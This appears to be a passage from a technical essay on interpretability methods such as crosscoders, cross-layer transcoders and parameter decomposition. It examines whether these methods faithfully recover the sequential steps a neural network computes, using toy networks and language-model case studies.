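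A crosscoder can't settle the question alone, because it describes activations but not how the network computes one layer's features from the previous layer's. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) reports that in a small story-writing model, the largest crosscoder feature at each MLP neuron accounted for only about 30% of the total feature input on average. Keeping only that feature at every neuron preserved about 10% of the MLP's performance, so knowing which features are active reveals little about what the MLP does with them.

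A more direct experiment would intervene in the language model. Suppose that layer 10 adds 2 to a feature. A researcher could subtract layer 10's output from the input to layer 11, while leaving it in the stream for every other layer, and then measure how much layer 11 adds to the feature. The possible accounts predict different results:

| Account | Layer 11 normally adds | Layer 11 adds without layer 10's output |
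|---|---|---|
| Persistence: the stream carries the feature upward | 0 | 0 |
| Amplification: layer 11 strengthens what it receives | 1 | 0 |
| Joint computation: both layers work from earlier information | 1 | 1 |
| Refinement: layer 11 supplies whatever is missing from a total of 3 | 1 | 3 |

Real results would probably fall between these cases. The researcher would also need the feature's direction at each layer, which a crosscoder's decoder could supply, and would have to check that layer 11 wasn't just reacting to an unfamiliar input. To show that the model uses the jointly computed feature, the researcher would have to remove both contributions and see whether later layers behave differently.

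Another approach splits up the trained weights instead of the activations. Shi and colleagues report that one such method recovered mechanisms spread over several layers in toy networks whose mechanisms were already known. The largest language model researchers have studied with these methods has four layers and about 67 million parameters, so the results can't yet show how common joint computation is in a model with dozens of layers.

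The closest existing result for a large model comes from Csordás and colleagues, who subtracted one layer's output from the input of a single later layer in Llama 3.1 70B. Most pairs of layers barely affected each other, which favours parallel work over amplification. But the researchers measured the change in the later layer's whole output, and if layer 11 amplified one feature among thousands, that change would have been too small to notice.

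## Cross-layer transcoders

Unlike a crosscoder, a transcoder imitates part of the network's computation. It takes the input of one MLP, computes a few active features from it, and uses them to predict the MLP's output. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to all layers together with the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and used it to draw graphs of the steps by which a model reaches a particular output. Researchers at Anthropic traced the Dallas question this way. The graphs have far fewer steps than the network has layers. The missing steps may have been repetition, or the method may have hidden real ones.

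### How a CLT works

A CLT has a set of features for each layer. A feature in layer $\ell$ reads the residual stream as it enters that layer's MLP, and helps to predict the output of that MLP and of every later one. If $h^\ell$ is the stream entering the MLP, the feature values are

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}\,h^{\ell}\right)$$

where JumpReLU replaces any value below a learned threshold with 0. The CLT predicts the MLP's output $y^\ell$ by adding up contributions from that layer and all the layers below:

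$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

In a three-layer model, the features that read at layer 1 help to predict all three MLP outputs, while those that read at layer 3 help to predict only the last. Training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty for active features:

$$\sum_{\ell}\lVert \hat{y}^{\ell}-y^{\ell}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\left(c\,\lVert D_i^{\ell}\rVert\,a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

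Here $D_i^\ell$ is all of a feature's decoder vectors joined end to end, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants. Since tanh levels off at 1, a strongly active feature incurs about the same penalty whether it writes to one layer or to ten. The crosscoder penalized a feature separately for each layer. The CLT's penalty therefore favors using one feature where several layers do similar things.

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. The largest CLT for the research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%.

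### From a network to a graph

The simplest use of a CLT is a replacement model, in which the CLT's predictions replace every MLP output and attention works as usual. The replacement for the 18-layer model gave the same top prediction as the original on about half of the test prompts. The test was fairly hard, because it included only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. But errors also build up, since each layer's errors distort the residual stream that later layers read.

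To match the original model more closely, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns and the numbers by which normalisation divides the stream. The local model uses these recorded values as constants. It also adds an error term to each predicted MLP output to make up for whatever the CLT missed. If the true output in some direction is 10 and the CLT predicts 8, the error term adds 2. The error terms guarantee that the local model reproduces the original's output exactly, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

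With attention and normalisation held constant, everything between one feature and the next is linear. The direct effect of a source feature $s$ on a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\sum_{\ell=\ell_s}^{\ell_t-1}\left(d_s^{\ell}\right)^{\top} J_{\ell}\;e_t$$

where $d_s^\ell$ is what the source writes at layer $\ell$, $e_t$ is the direction that the target reads, and $J_\ell$ is the matrix that describes how the residual connections and fixed attention carry information between the two places. The effects on a feature add up exactly to its input. If a feature with a threshold of 1 receives 1.4 from one feature, −0.3 from another and 0.2 from an error term, its input is 1.3 and it is active.

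These effects are the edges of an attribution graph. The nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the likely output tokens. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph by influence. Suppose feature A supplies half of the input to feature B, and B supplies 40% of the input to the answer. A then has a 20% influence on the answer through B, plus any influence through other routes. Keeping the nodes that account for about 80% of the total influence typically leaves a tenth of the nodes. The researchers then group related features by hand. For example, three features that respond to the word "digital" in different contexts become a single box in the diagram.

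### What happens to the layers

Each feature in an attribution graph is assigned to the layer where it reads, and direct effects run only from lower layers to higher ones, so features that read at the same layer cannot affect each other. The graph therefore has the same partial order as the network, but its edges also show which later features depend on which earlier ones, at least in the local replacement model.

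With a CLT, however, chains of repeated features disappear. Ameisen and colleagues compared graphs for the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph contained a seven-step path of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The CLT merged them into features at layer 1.

Such chains of repeated features may arise because the residual stream grows with depth, so later layers may have to amplify early information to keep it readable. A graph with one Copenhagen node is easier to read than one with seven, and less likely to break off where the dictionary lacks a feature for one link.

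When two layers both add to a feature, a single CLT feature can predict both contributions, so the graph can't show whether the later layer amplified the feature or the two layers computed it jointly.

Merging can also remove more interesting steps. In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and then Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other. The CLT graph doesn't show this interaction, and Ameisen and colleagues say the CLT is unfaithful if the interaction also happens in the original model. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy model in which a CLT replaces a multi-step computation with single-step ones.

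The method also leaves out how attention patterns form, so it misses the dependency between the two layers of an induction circuit. When a text about "Aunt Sally" mentions "Aunt" again, the attribution graph shows that the earlier "Sally" made "Sally" more likely as the next token, but not why the induction head attended to that earlier token.

Some large-scale differences between layers remain. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, recorded which CLT features were active on paragraphs in English, French and Chinese. They compared how many features a paragraph shared with its translation and with unrelated paragraphs. The overlap between translations was greatest in the middle layers, while features near the start and end were much more specific to one language. This fits the idea that early layers assemble words and late layers choose output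 tokens, but the boundaries between these groups of layers remain unclear.

### Cross-layer and per-layer transcoders

Ameisen and colleagues found that CLTs did better than per-layer transcoders with the same number of features on every measure of reconstruction and interpretability they used. A CLT takes more compute to train because it has many more decoder weights. When both were trained with the same amount of compute, CLTs did better on some measures and about the same on others.

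The graphs differed more. These scores come from two example prompts, with 10 million features for each method:

| Measure | Cross-layer | Per-layer |
|---|---|---|
| Average path length, on an analogy between capitals | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Completeness score, on a sentence from a patent document | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement score, on the same sentence | 0.61 | 0.37 |

The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features and tokens rather than error terms. The stricter replacement score counts only influence that runs from the prompt to the answer, not influence that starts at an error term. Shorter paths raise the replacement score. If features explain 80% of the input at every step, they explain 64% of a two-step path but only 41% of a four-step one. Much of the CLT's advantage on this score therefore probably comes from having fewer steps, rather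 than from describing each step better.

Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, ran an independent comparison on transformers that classify images. These models divide an image into patches and process them as tokens. The researchers replaced the MLPs of a 12-layer model with each type of transcoder and measured its accuracy (in percent):

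| Image set | Original | Last five MLPs, per-layer | Last five MLPs, cross-layer | All MLPs, per-layer | All MLPs, cross-layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.7 | 61.1 | 62.1 | 53.9 | 51.1 |
| COCO | 43.1 | 43.0 | 43.1 | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| ImageNet-100 | 80.4 | 80.0 | 80.4 | 70.1 | 68.9 |

The two types had very similar accuracy. CLTs were slightly better when they replaced only the last five MLPs and slightly worse when they replaced all of them. Accuracy is a coarse measure, since two replacement models can reach the same label by different steps, but the result gives little reason to think that imitating these MLPs requires cross-layer connections.

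Chatzoudis and colleagues also measured how much each layer's features contributed to the CLT's predictions. At the image patches, features that take their input from a given layer explained most of that layer's MLP output, so the CLT worked much like separate transcoders. At the extra token that collects information for the final classification, features from many earlier layers contributed. But these scores describe how the CLT makes its predictions, and the original model may not use the same layers.

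### Testing a graph on the original model

An attribution graph is a hypothesis about the original network, and researchers test it by changing features in that network. A CLT feature writes to many layers, so they must choose a range of layers for the change. Ameisen and colleagues calculate the altered MLP outputs in advance, hold the MLPs at those values up to the end of the range, and let the rest of the model run normally.

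This makes some successes trivial. Within the range, direct effects on other features have to agree with the graph, because the experiment uses the same decoder vectors and fixed attention patterns. The real test is whether later effects also agree. If the graph shows A activating B, which activates C, suppressing A reduces B almost automatically, but the original model determines what happens to C.

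Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in the graph on 20 prompts and compared the effect on later features with the graph's prediction. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is good evidence that the graphs capture real relationships. They also perturbed the residual stream in both the original model and the local replacement model. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Per-layer transcoders gave broadly similar cosines, so merging steps did not make the CLT clearly more faithful.

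The tests can show that a group of features affects the answer, but they are weak evidence that the effect happens at a particular depth. This is because the researchers usually reported, for each group, the range of layers with the largest effect on the output, and often had to push features to a negative multiple of their normal value.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

The clearest example of ordered and parallel steps in these graphs is a simple sum. Given "calc: 36+59=", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 95. In the attribution graph, one pathway estimates the size of the sum while another works out its last digit:

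| Step | Estimating the size | Finding the last digit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rough size of each number | Last digit of each number |
| 2 | "Add something near 57" | "Add something ending in 9" |
| 3 | "Something near 36 plus something near 60" | "Ends in 6 plus ends in 9" |
| 4 | "The sum is near 92" | "The sum ends in 5" |
| 5 | Both pathways combine to favour 95 | |

The two pathways can run in parallel, but within each one, every step uses the result of the step before it. The last step uses both pathways to reach 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The full graph is more complicated and also includes a pathway of intermediate precision.

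At least one of these dependencies follows from how the features work. The features in step 3 act as a lookup table, and the model can't skip straight from the two numbers to a general feature for their sum. Suppose a single feature had to respond to every pair that adds up to 5, including 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Its input is a sum of separate parts for each number, so its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 have the same total as its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. If both correct pairs exceed the threshold, at least one of the wrong pairs must exceed it too. A feature for the sum therefore needs lookup features below it. (The lookup features also raise the scores of answers ending in 5 directly, so part of their effect skips step 4.)

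The interventions support the division into pathways. Suppressing the features for a last digit of 6 or 9 also suppressed the rest of the last-digit pathway but left the size estimate mostly intact. Suppressing the rough-size features had the reverse effect. With the features for the final 6 suppressed, Haiku answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. The account is incomplete, though, because suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91 rather than the 92 that the same reasoning predicts.

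In school addition, a child adds 6 and 9 first and carries the 1 before working out the tens, so the tens digit depends on the last digit. Haiku's pathways avoid this dependency because the estimate of the total already includes the carry. When Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues asked Haiku how it had reached 95, it described the school method, so a model's own explanation is not a reliable guide to the order of its internal steps.

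The lookup features also work outside arithmetic problems. The "6 plus 9" feature, for example, is active in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the model predicts the last digit of the year. The journal dates from about 1960, and 1959 + 36 gives 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is some of the method's best evidence of productive continuity, because changing one intermediate product changed the final output as the account predicts.

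### Public tools

Anthropic has not released its CLTs, but others have built open versions. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) provide a library that trains CLTs, describes their features automatically and displays the resulting graphs. They trained a CLT with about a million features for the 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips. On that model and GPT-2, their CLTs explained roughly 70–80% of the variance in MLP outputs, with replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95. These scores can't be compared directly with those in the table above, which come from a single prompt on another model.

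Other public tools include EleutherAI's training code, Circuit-Tracer, which computes and prunes the graphs, and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and graphs. Researchers can also use the graph method without cross-layer features. For example, *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used per-layer transcoders to study Gemma 3 4B, which handles both images and text.

Compute is still a limit. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 would take about 3,800 hours on one H100. The results also take effort to interpret. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

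### Features that are single neurons

Researchers developed transcoders partly because individual neurons seemed too hard to interpret. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that many transcoder features are nevertheless close copies of single neurons. They searched 13 public per-layer transcoders for features whose input and output directions both closely matched those of one neuron. These features were a minority of each dictionary but accounted for over half of the feature activity in late layers and almost none in the early layers of Gemma 3 4B.

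The neuron-like features also seem to account for most of a transcoder's ability to reproduce how the MLP's output responds to small input changes. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the transcoder's response with the MLP's on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. A transcoder for one layer of Gemma 3 4B scored about 0.3. Its neuron-like features alone scored the same, and all its other features together scored only about 0.05. When the researchers retrained the transcoders from a different random start, most of the features that appeared both times were neuron-like.

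This matters for the question of stages because a neuron belongs to one layer. If a late-layer feature is really a neuron, one layer computes it, and we need not suppose that several layers share the work. For example, earlier work had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B largely to 28 neurons in the MLP of layer 18, and Shabalin and Piotrowski found transcoder features that matched these neurons. Removing their contributions lowered the model's accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

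Transcoder features can detect some things that individual neurons don't. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that detect a particular two-word phrase. The best dictionary feature responded most strongly to the phrase in about 76% of cases, while the best neuron almost never did. Such features could come from combinations of neurons, but the researchers doubt that the original model represents all of them.

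They also ran a preliminary study of two public CLTs, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 depending on the layer and model. They take this, together with their other results, as a sign that the cross-layer connections do not reflect what the model does. That may be right, but joint computation would produce the same pattern, since a feature that neurons in several layers compute together shouldn't look like any one of them. The test of how outputs respond to small changes might help to separate these explanations, but it covered only per-layer transcoders. Training a CLT on a network whose steps researchers already know would be a more direct test.

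## A two-step network that its transcoder described as one step

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* runs this test on a network small enough to check by hand. The network takes four inputs, each +1 or −1, and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), which is true when a differs from b and c differs from d. The researchers set the weights instead of training them, so they knew exactly which steps the network takes.

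It has two MLP layers with residual connections and no attention. The first layer has four neurons:

$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1) \qquad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1)$$
$$g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1) \qquad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

Neuron e outputs 1 when a is +1 and b is −1, and f outputs 1 in the reverse case, so e + f is 1 when a and b differ and 0 when they match. Neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer has a single neuron, which outputs 1 only if both pairs differ:

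$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

These are the values for one input that makes the expression true and one that makes it false:

| Neuron | a = +1, b = −1, c = −1, d = +1 | a = +1, b = −1, c = +1, d = +1 |
|---|---|---|
| e | ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1 | ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1 |
| f | ReLU(−1 − 1 − 1) = 0 | ReLU(−1 − 1 − 1) = 0 |
| g | ReLU(−1 − 1 − 1) = 0 | ReLU(1 − 1 − 1) = 0 |
| h | ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1 | ReLU(1 − 1 − 1) = 0 |
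| i | ReLU(2 − 1) = 1 (true) | ReLU(1 − 1) = 0 (false) |

These two layers are stages in the demanding sense, since the second performs a different operation and depends on the first layer's output. If an experimenter removes that output from the second layer's input, the last neuron computes ReLU(−1) = 0 for every input, so the network can never output "true".

### A lookup table in the first layer

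The researchers trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly. But with enough pressure to use few features, none of its second-layer features activated. First-layer features that read a, b, c and d predicted the second layer's output directly, through their extra decoders.

Only eight features stayed in use, and they work as a lookup table. Four correspond to the four input combinations that make the expression true, and set the intermediate and final values at the same time. Each of the other four detects a match in one pair and cancels that pair's values.

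A simplified version shows why one step can be enough. The sum a − b + c − d equals 4 for the input (+1, −1, +1, −1) and at most 2 for the other 15 inputs. A feature that reads this sum with a threshold of 3 is active only on that input, and a decoder weight of ¼ makes it add 1 to i. Three similar features cover the other true combinations, and copies of the four first-layer neurons supply e, f, g and h, all without any feature reading the first layer's output.

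Per-layer transcoders also reproduced the network perfectly, but their second-layer features read only e, f, g and h, as the real neuron does. Those features could have read the original inputs instead, because the residual stream still carries them.

The CLT is therefore not mechanistically faithful, because it does not reach its outputs by the same steps as the original network. Readers of its graph would conclude that the two layers compute the answer together from the same inputs, as in cross-layer superposition.

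### Why the training loss rewards the shortcut

A CLT resembles a very wide, shallow network because its early features can write to every later layer. Such networks can approximate deep ones but usually need many more neurons, so one might expect a CLT to learn the real steps, since representing them takes fewer features.

The sparsity penalty works against this, because it depends on the joined length of a feature's decoder vectors, and its tanh levels off as that length grows. Suppose that every decoder vector has length 1, the feature's value is 1, and the constant inside the tanh is also 1. The penalties are:

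| Layers that need a contribution | One feature writes to all of them | A separate feature for each layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 1.52 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 3.05 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 7.62 |

Once a feature is active, giving it an extra decoder adds very little to the sparsity penalty, while activating a new feature at a later layer adds the full amount. In the toy network, a faithful description of a true input needs three active features, two for the first layer and one for the second. The trained CLT used only one.

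This discount is useful in the case it was meant for, when ten layers repeat the same feature. But the loss does not distinguish a layer that repeats a feature from one that turns it into something new.

### Signs of the same effect in language models

The researchers call the shift of deep computations into early features "depth collapse" and looked for it in two language models. For GPT-2 Small, they trained a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders with about 10,000 features per layer. The CLT's first layer often had more than three times as many active features as its later layers, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers of active features at every layer.

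For Gemma 2 2B, they used existing public transcoders to draw attribution graphs for several dozen prompts, and added up how much the features at each layer contributed to the model's top prediction. With per-layer transcoders, the running total grew roughly linearly from the first layer to the last. With the cross-layer transcoder (CLT), nearly all of the total came from the first two layers.

Depth collapse predicts both results, but a perfectly faithful CLT might produce them too. If a feature appears at layer 1 and persists up to layer 20, the CLT can represent it once, at layer 1, while per-layer transcoders may represent it 20 times. Merging this real repetition also shifts activity towards the early layers.

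A more specific example comes from the MIT License, a short and very common software licence containing the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". The researchers asked why Gemma predicts "sell" after "and/or". In the per-layer transcoders, they found two groups of late features, one that promotes all forms of "sell" and one that responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes other verbs in that tense. The second group isn't specific to licences, and it was active on 11 of 20 new prompts that contained such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. When the researchers set these features to a negative multiple of their normal value, the model predicted "selling" instead of "sell", and something similar happened in a made-up licence.

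They found no counterpart to the verb features in the CLT. Its "sell" features connected mainly to features in the first two layers that identify particular tokens or are active on almost everything. A reader would think from the CLT graph that the model had simply memorised the licence, but from the other graph that it mostly used ordinary grammar, with a little memorisation.

The researchers admit that nobody knows the true steps here, so the CLT could be right and the grammar found with the per-layer transcoders could be an artifact. The change to "selling" supports the grammar account but isn't conclusive, because a negative multiple can push the model towards a different verb form as well as remove support for the present tense.

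### Does it matter if the outputs agree?

One objection from readers is that a single layer can compute the same Boolean function, so it isn't obvious why it matters which circuit the CLT shows. The researchers reply that a CLT is supposed to show how the original model solved the task, not to achieve perfect reconstruction.

Another objection is that unfaithfulness should matter only if it leads to wrong predictions on unusual inputs. It could do so here. If all the inputs double, to (+2, −2, +2, −2), the original network has e = 3 and g = 3, so i = 5, but the simplified lookup table gives 8 × ¼ = 2. The researchers agreed that such a test would be interesting, but they don't think faithfulness amounts to passing it. For example, repeated addition and the school method of multiplying whole numbers always give the same answer, even though their steps differ.

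Which side is right depends on what the explanation is for. If the aim is only to predict outputs, agreement on all realistic inputs may be enough. Someone who wants to intervene at a particular layer also needs to know the network's steps. The CLT implies that the second layer doesn't need the first layer's results, and an experimenter who relied on that would break the network.

A third objection is that the licence example shows only that one CLT missed one feature. The researchers answer that such omissions should be systematic because the loss encourages them. Their theoretical argument is good, but a single example can't show how often the omissions happen.

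They suggest several remedies but had not tested any of them systematically. They think the most promising is a penalty that adds up the separate lengths of a feature's decoder vectors, so that the penalty for writing to ten layers is ten times the penalty for writing to one, instead of about three times. Someone who had tried this on Qwen 3 reported little difference in how active features were spread over the layers. The tanh may be the reason, since in the example above the penalty for one feature that writes to two layers would rise only from 0.89 to 0.96, still far below the 1.52 for two features.

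Another remedy is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. With a limit of five layers, this would also cut the number of decoder matrices in an 80-layer model from 3,240 to about 400. A CLT could still skip a step within those five layers, but it couldn't skip steps all the way from the first layer to the last.

### Ordinary transcoders can be unfaithful too

A transcoder can misrepresent a network even if each feature writes to only one layer. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, started with a one-layer network that computes the absolute value of each input, which takes two neurons per input:

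$$|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

Some inputs were random numbers between −1 and 1, and the rest were 0. A transcoder trained on this network easily found the same two neurons for each input. Olah then repeated one data point, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 everywhere else, until it made up 5% of the data. The transcoder then learned an extra feature that detected this point and produced the whole answer at once. The original network has not memorised the point and handles the three positions separately.

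Sparsity is again the cause, because the memorised feature lets the transcoder handle a common input with one active feature instead of three. Olah found that such features depend on the product of the input's frequency and the strength of the sparsity penalty.

Suppose the extra feature is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and writes its value to the first three outputs. On the repeated point, all three outputs are 1, which is correct. If x₁ falls to 0.9, the feature's value and all three outputs fall to 0.9, whereas in the original network only the first output changes.

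Olah's proposed remedy uses this difference. A network's Jacobian is the table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. He added a penalty for any mismatch between the transcoder's Jacobian and the original network's, and the memorised feature disappeared, though some features remained slightly distorted. He warns that a transcoder might learn to manipulate its Jacobian, and that a perfect match may not even be desirable in networks with superposition. He describes the note as very preliminary.

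Olah thinks the damage is limited because a transcoder must match the network's state after every step. If two sorting programs have the same contents in memory after every operation, they are probably running the same algorithm. Ameisen and colleagues hoped that matching every layer would help CLTs in the same way. The safeguard is weaker for a CLT, as the XOR network shows. The CLT had the correct values of e, f, g and h after the first step, but it calculated the final answer directly from the inputs instead of from those values. A sorting program could also have the right contents in memory at every step by recomputing them each time from the original list.

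### Do cross-layer methods restore the stages or replace them?

Much of what a stack of layers does is repetition, and a good explanation should leave it out. On this view, when a CLT merges a chain of seven Copenhagen features into one layer, it removes links that explained nothing, and the steps that remain are the real stages. The best evidence for this view is that some intermediate steps remain. The features for Texas stayed in the graph of the Dallas question, and the lookup features stayed in the graph of the sum 36 + 59, even though the loss rewards shortcuts. When researchers changed these features in the original model, its answers changed mostly as the graphs predicted.

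There is reason to expect transcoders to represent intermediate steps that many computations share, because doing so takes fewer features. Suppose a model knows which of 50 states each of 1,000 cities is in, and 10 facts about every state. A transcoder that goes through the state needs 1,000 features to get from city to state and 500 to get from state and question to answer, or 1,500 in total. One that goes straight from city and question to answer needs 10,000. The XOR network has only four true combinations, so its lookup table needed few features. The researchers who built the network concede that lookup tables may be infeasible in larger settings.

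By the same reasoning, a bigger dictionary has more room for shortcuts. Ameisen and colleagues found signs that larger CLTs were slightly less faithful than smaller ones when they compared how perturbations spread through the two models. Depth collapse could explain this, although they suspect part of the mismatch comes from holding normalisation constant.

The opposing view is that a CLT graph describes a stand-in for the original model. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, compare the replacement model to a model organism, such as a mouse that biologists study to learn about humans. The findings carry over only as far as the two are alike, and Šekrst and Geld think researchers often question this likeness but seldom test it. They also point out that if faithfulness means matching outputs, two different mechanisms with the same outputs count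 as equally faithful. The XOR network is a clear example.

The comparison may be too generous to transcoders. Biologists have an independent reason to expect a mouse's heart to work like a human's, because the two species share an ancestor, but the only reason to expect a transcoder to work like the original model is that it was trained to copy the original's activations, which many mechanisms can do. Ameisen and colleagues didn't rely on matching outputs alone, though, since they also tested how the two models respond to perturbations. Šekrst and Geld accept that interventions have some independent value, because the original model itself answered "Sacramento" when researchers replaced the Texas features. They think this reduces the problem without removing it, since the replaced features still belonged to the transcoder.

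Shabalin and Piotrowski give another reason to doubt that transcoder features are the model's own parts. In Gemma 3 4B, they kept a small share of the MLP neurons and trained a single linear map to correct the output. This replacement matched the model's predictions better than transcoders did, but reproduced the activations less accurately. So some of what transcoders capture doesn't seem to affect the model's behaviour. This is weaker evidence about CLTs, because the experiment tested what a replacement can leave out, not whether it skips steps.

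Ameisen and colleagues write that the CLT "has a different causal structure than the underlying model". The evidence suggests that a CLT restores some stages and loses others. If a step appears in the graph and an intervention on the original model confirms it, the model probably takes that step, but it may also take steps that are missing from the graph. A confirmed path in a CLT graph is therefore better evidence for a minimum number of steps than for the exact number.

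### Splitting up the weights instead

A transcoder can take shortcuts because it has its own weights. A third route is to split up the weights of the original network. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, treat all of a network's weights as one long list of numbers and write it as a sum of components. The components have to add up to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible for any one input, and each should be as simple as possible. For example,

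$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}$$

If an input is zero in its second position, the network needs only the first component to process it.

A component can include weights from several layers. If a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in neurons scattered over several layers, all the relevant weights could form one component, and removing it should affect the network only on inputs where it uses the fact. Braun and colleagues describe their components as "steps in the neural network's algorithm", in contrast to features, which represent properties of the input.

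They tested this on a small network that computes x + ReLU(x) for 100 separate inputs with only 50 neurons, 25 in each of two layers. The method found components that mostly handled one input each and used neurons from both layers. It made more mistakes than when all the neurons were in one layer, and more of the components mixed two inputs. Layers still influence the result, because the method measures simplicity one weight matrix at a time and so may treat a computation spread over two layers as more complex than the same computation in one.

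A decomposition can be a lookup table, the same kind of trick the CLT learned, even when its components must add up to the real weights. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes one that has a separate small component for every text in the training data, chosen to give the right output on that text. One leftover component, which no text needs, makes the total equal the original weights. The network needs only one component for each text and its outputs are perfect, but the decomposition reveals nothing about how the model works.

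They solve this by requiring that the components a text doesn't need can be removed in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output. The lookup table fails this test because leaving in the components for a few other texts would change the output. Since nobody can try every combination, they train the components against an optimiser that searches for the most damaging combinations. The method's predecessor, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), tried combinations at random.

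Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a small four-layer language model. They split its 24 weight matrices into 38,912 pieces, each reading one direction and writing one direction. About 10,000 pieces stayed in use, and the average token needed 205 of them. Randomly weakening the unneeded pieces raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.84. An optimiser that searched for the most damaging way to weaken these pieces did moderate damage after 20 steps, with a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original predictions, but after 160 steps the divergence was 25. So the decomposition is far from fully faithful by its own standard. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness isn't desirable, because the optimiser can exploit noise in parts of the network that hardly matter, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

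They also compared the method with transcoders by replacing all four MLPs. When they trained each method in its usual way, theirs lost less performance than per-layer or cross-layer transcoders at the same sparsity. It had no clear advantage when they trained all the methods on the same objectives, although the transcoders fitted their training objective more narrowly.

These later methods split each weight matrix separately, so researchers have to reassemble any component that spans several layers. *Cross-Layer Clustering for Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* groups pieces that tend to be important on the same inputs. It recovered the known mechanisms in synthetic networks, and in small language models it found groups spread over several layers that seemed to track features such as verb tense or the main entities in a text. These groups are hypotheses that still need causal tests. Bushnaq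 and colleagues group pieces only by whether they are important at the same token, so their method could miss the connection between the two halves of an induction circuit.

Grouping also makes stages harder to find. If one layer produces something that only one later layer uses, the model needs both layers on the same inputs, so a method that groups weights by when they matter will tend to put the two steps into one component. In a discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a reader worried that the method relies on each piece mattering for only a few tokens. One of the researchers replied that it can find pieces that nearly every token uses, such as the two behind an attention layer's general tendency to attend to the previous token, but conceded that it has no incentive to separate circuits that are always used together. So parameter decomposition gives better assurance that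 the parts belong to the original network, but researchers still have to work out which part depends on which.

### How to tell a restored step from a skipped one

Removing e, f, g and h from what the second layer reads, while leaving the original inputs in place, tests the CLT's description of the XOR network. For the input (+1, −1, −1, +1), the CLT predicts that i will still be 1, because its features read only a, b, c and d. In the real network, i falls to 0.

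For a language model, a researcher could adapt the subtraction experiment that would tell amplification from joint computation. Suppose that a CLT feature reads at layer 5 and helps to predict the MLP output at layer 12. The researcher would subtract everything that the MLPs in layers 5 to 11 wrote from the input to layer 12 alone. There are three main possibilities:

| Layer 12's contribution | What layer 12 relied on | Did the CLT skip a step? |
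|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | Information available before layer 5 | No, the layers worked in parallel |
| Falls | An earlier copy of the same feature | No, layer 12 amplified it |
| Falls | A different feature | Yes |

The "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features, whose interaction is missing from the CLT graph, would be a good place to start. The hardest part would be telling the last two rows apart. A feature's direction can rotate between layers, so a different direction doesn't prove a different feature, and the researcher would also have to check whether the two directions are active on the same inputs. Layer 12 might also fail only because its altered input is unfamiliar.

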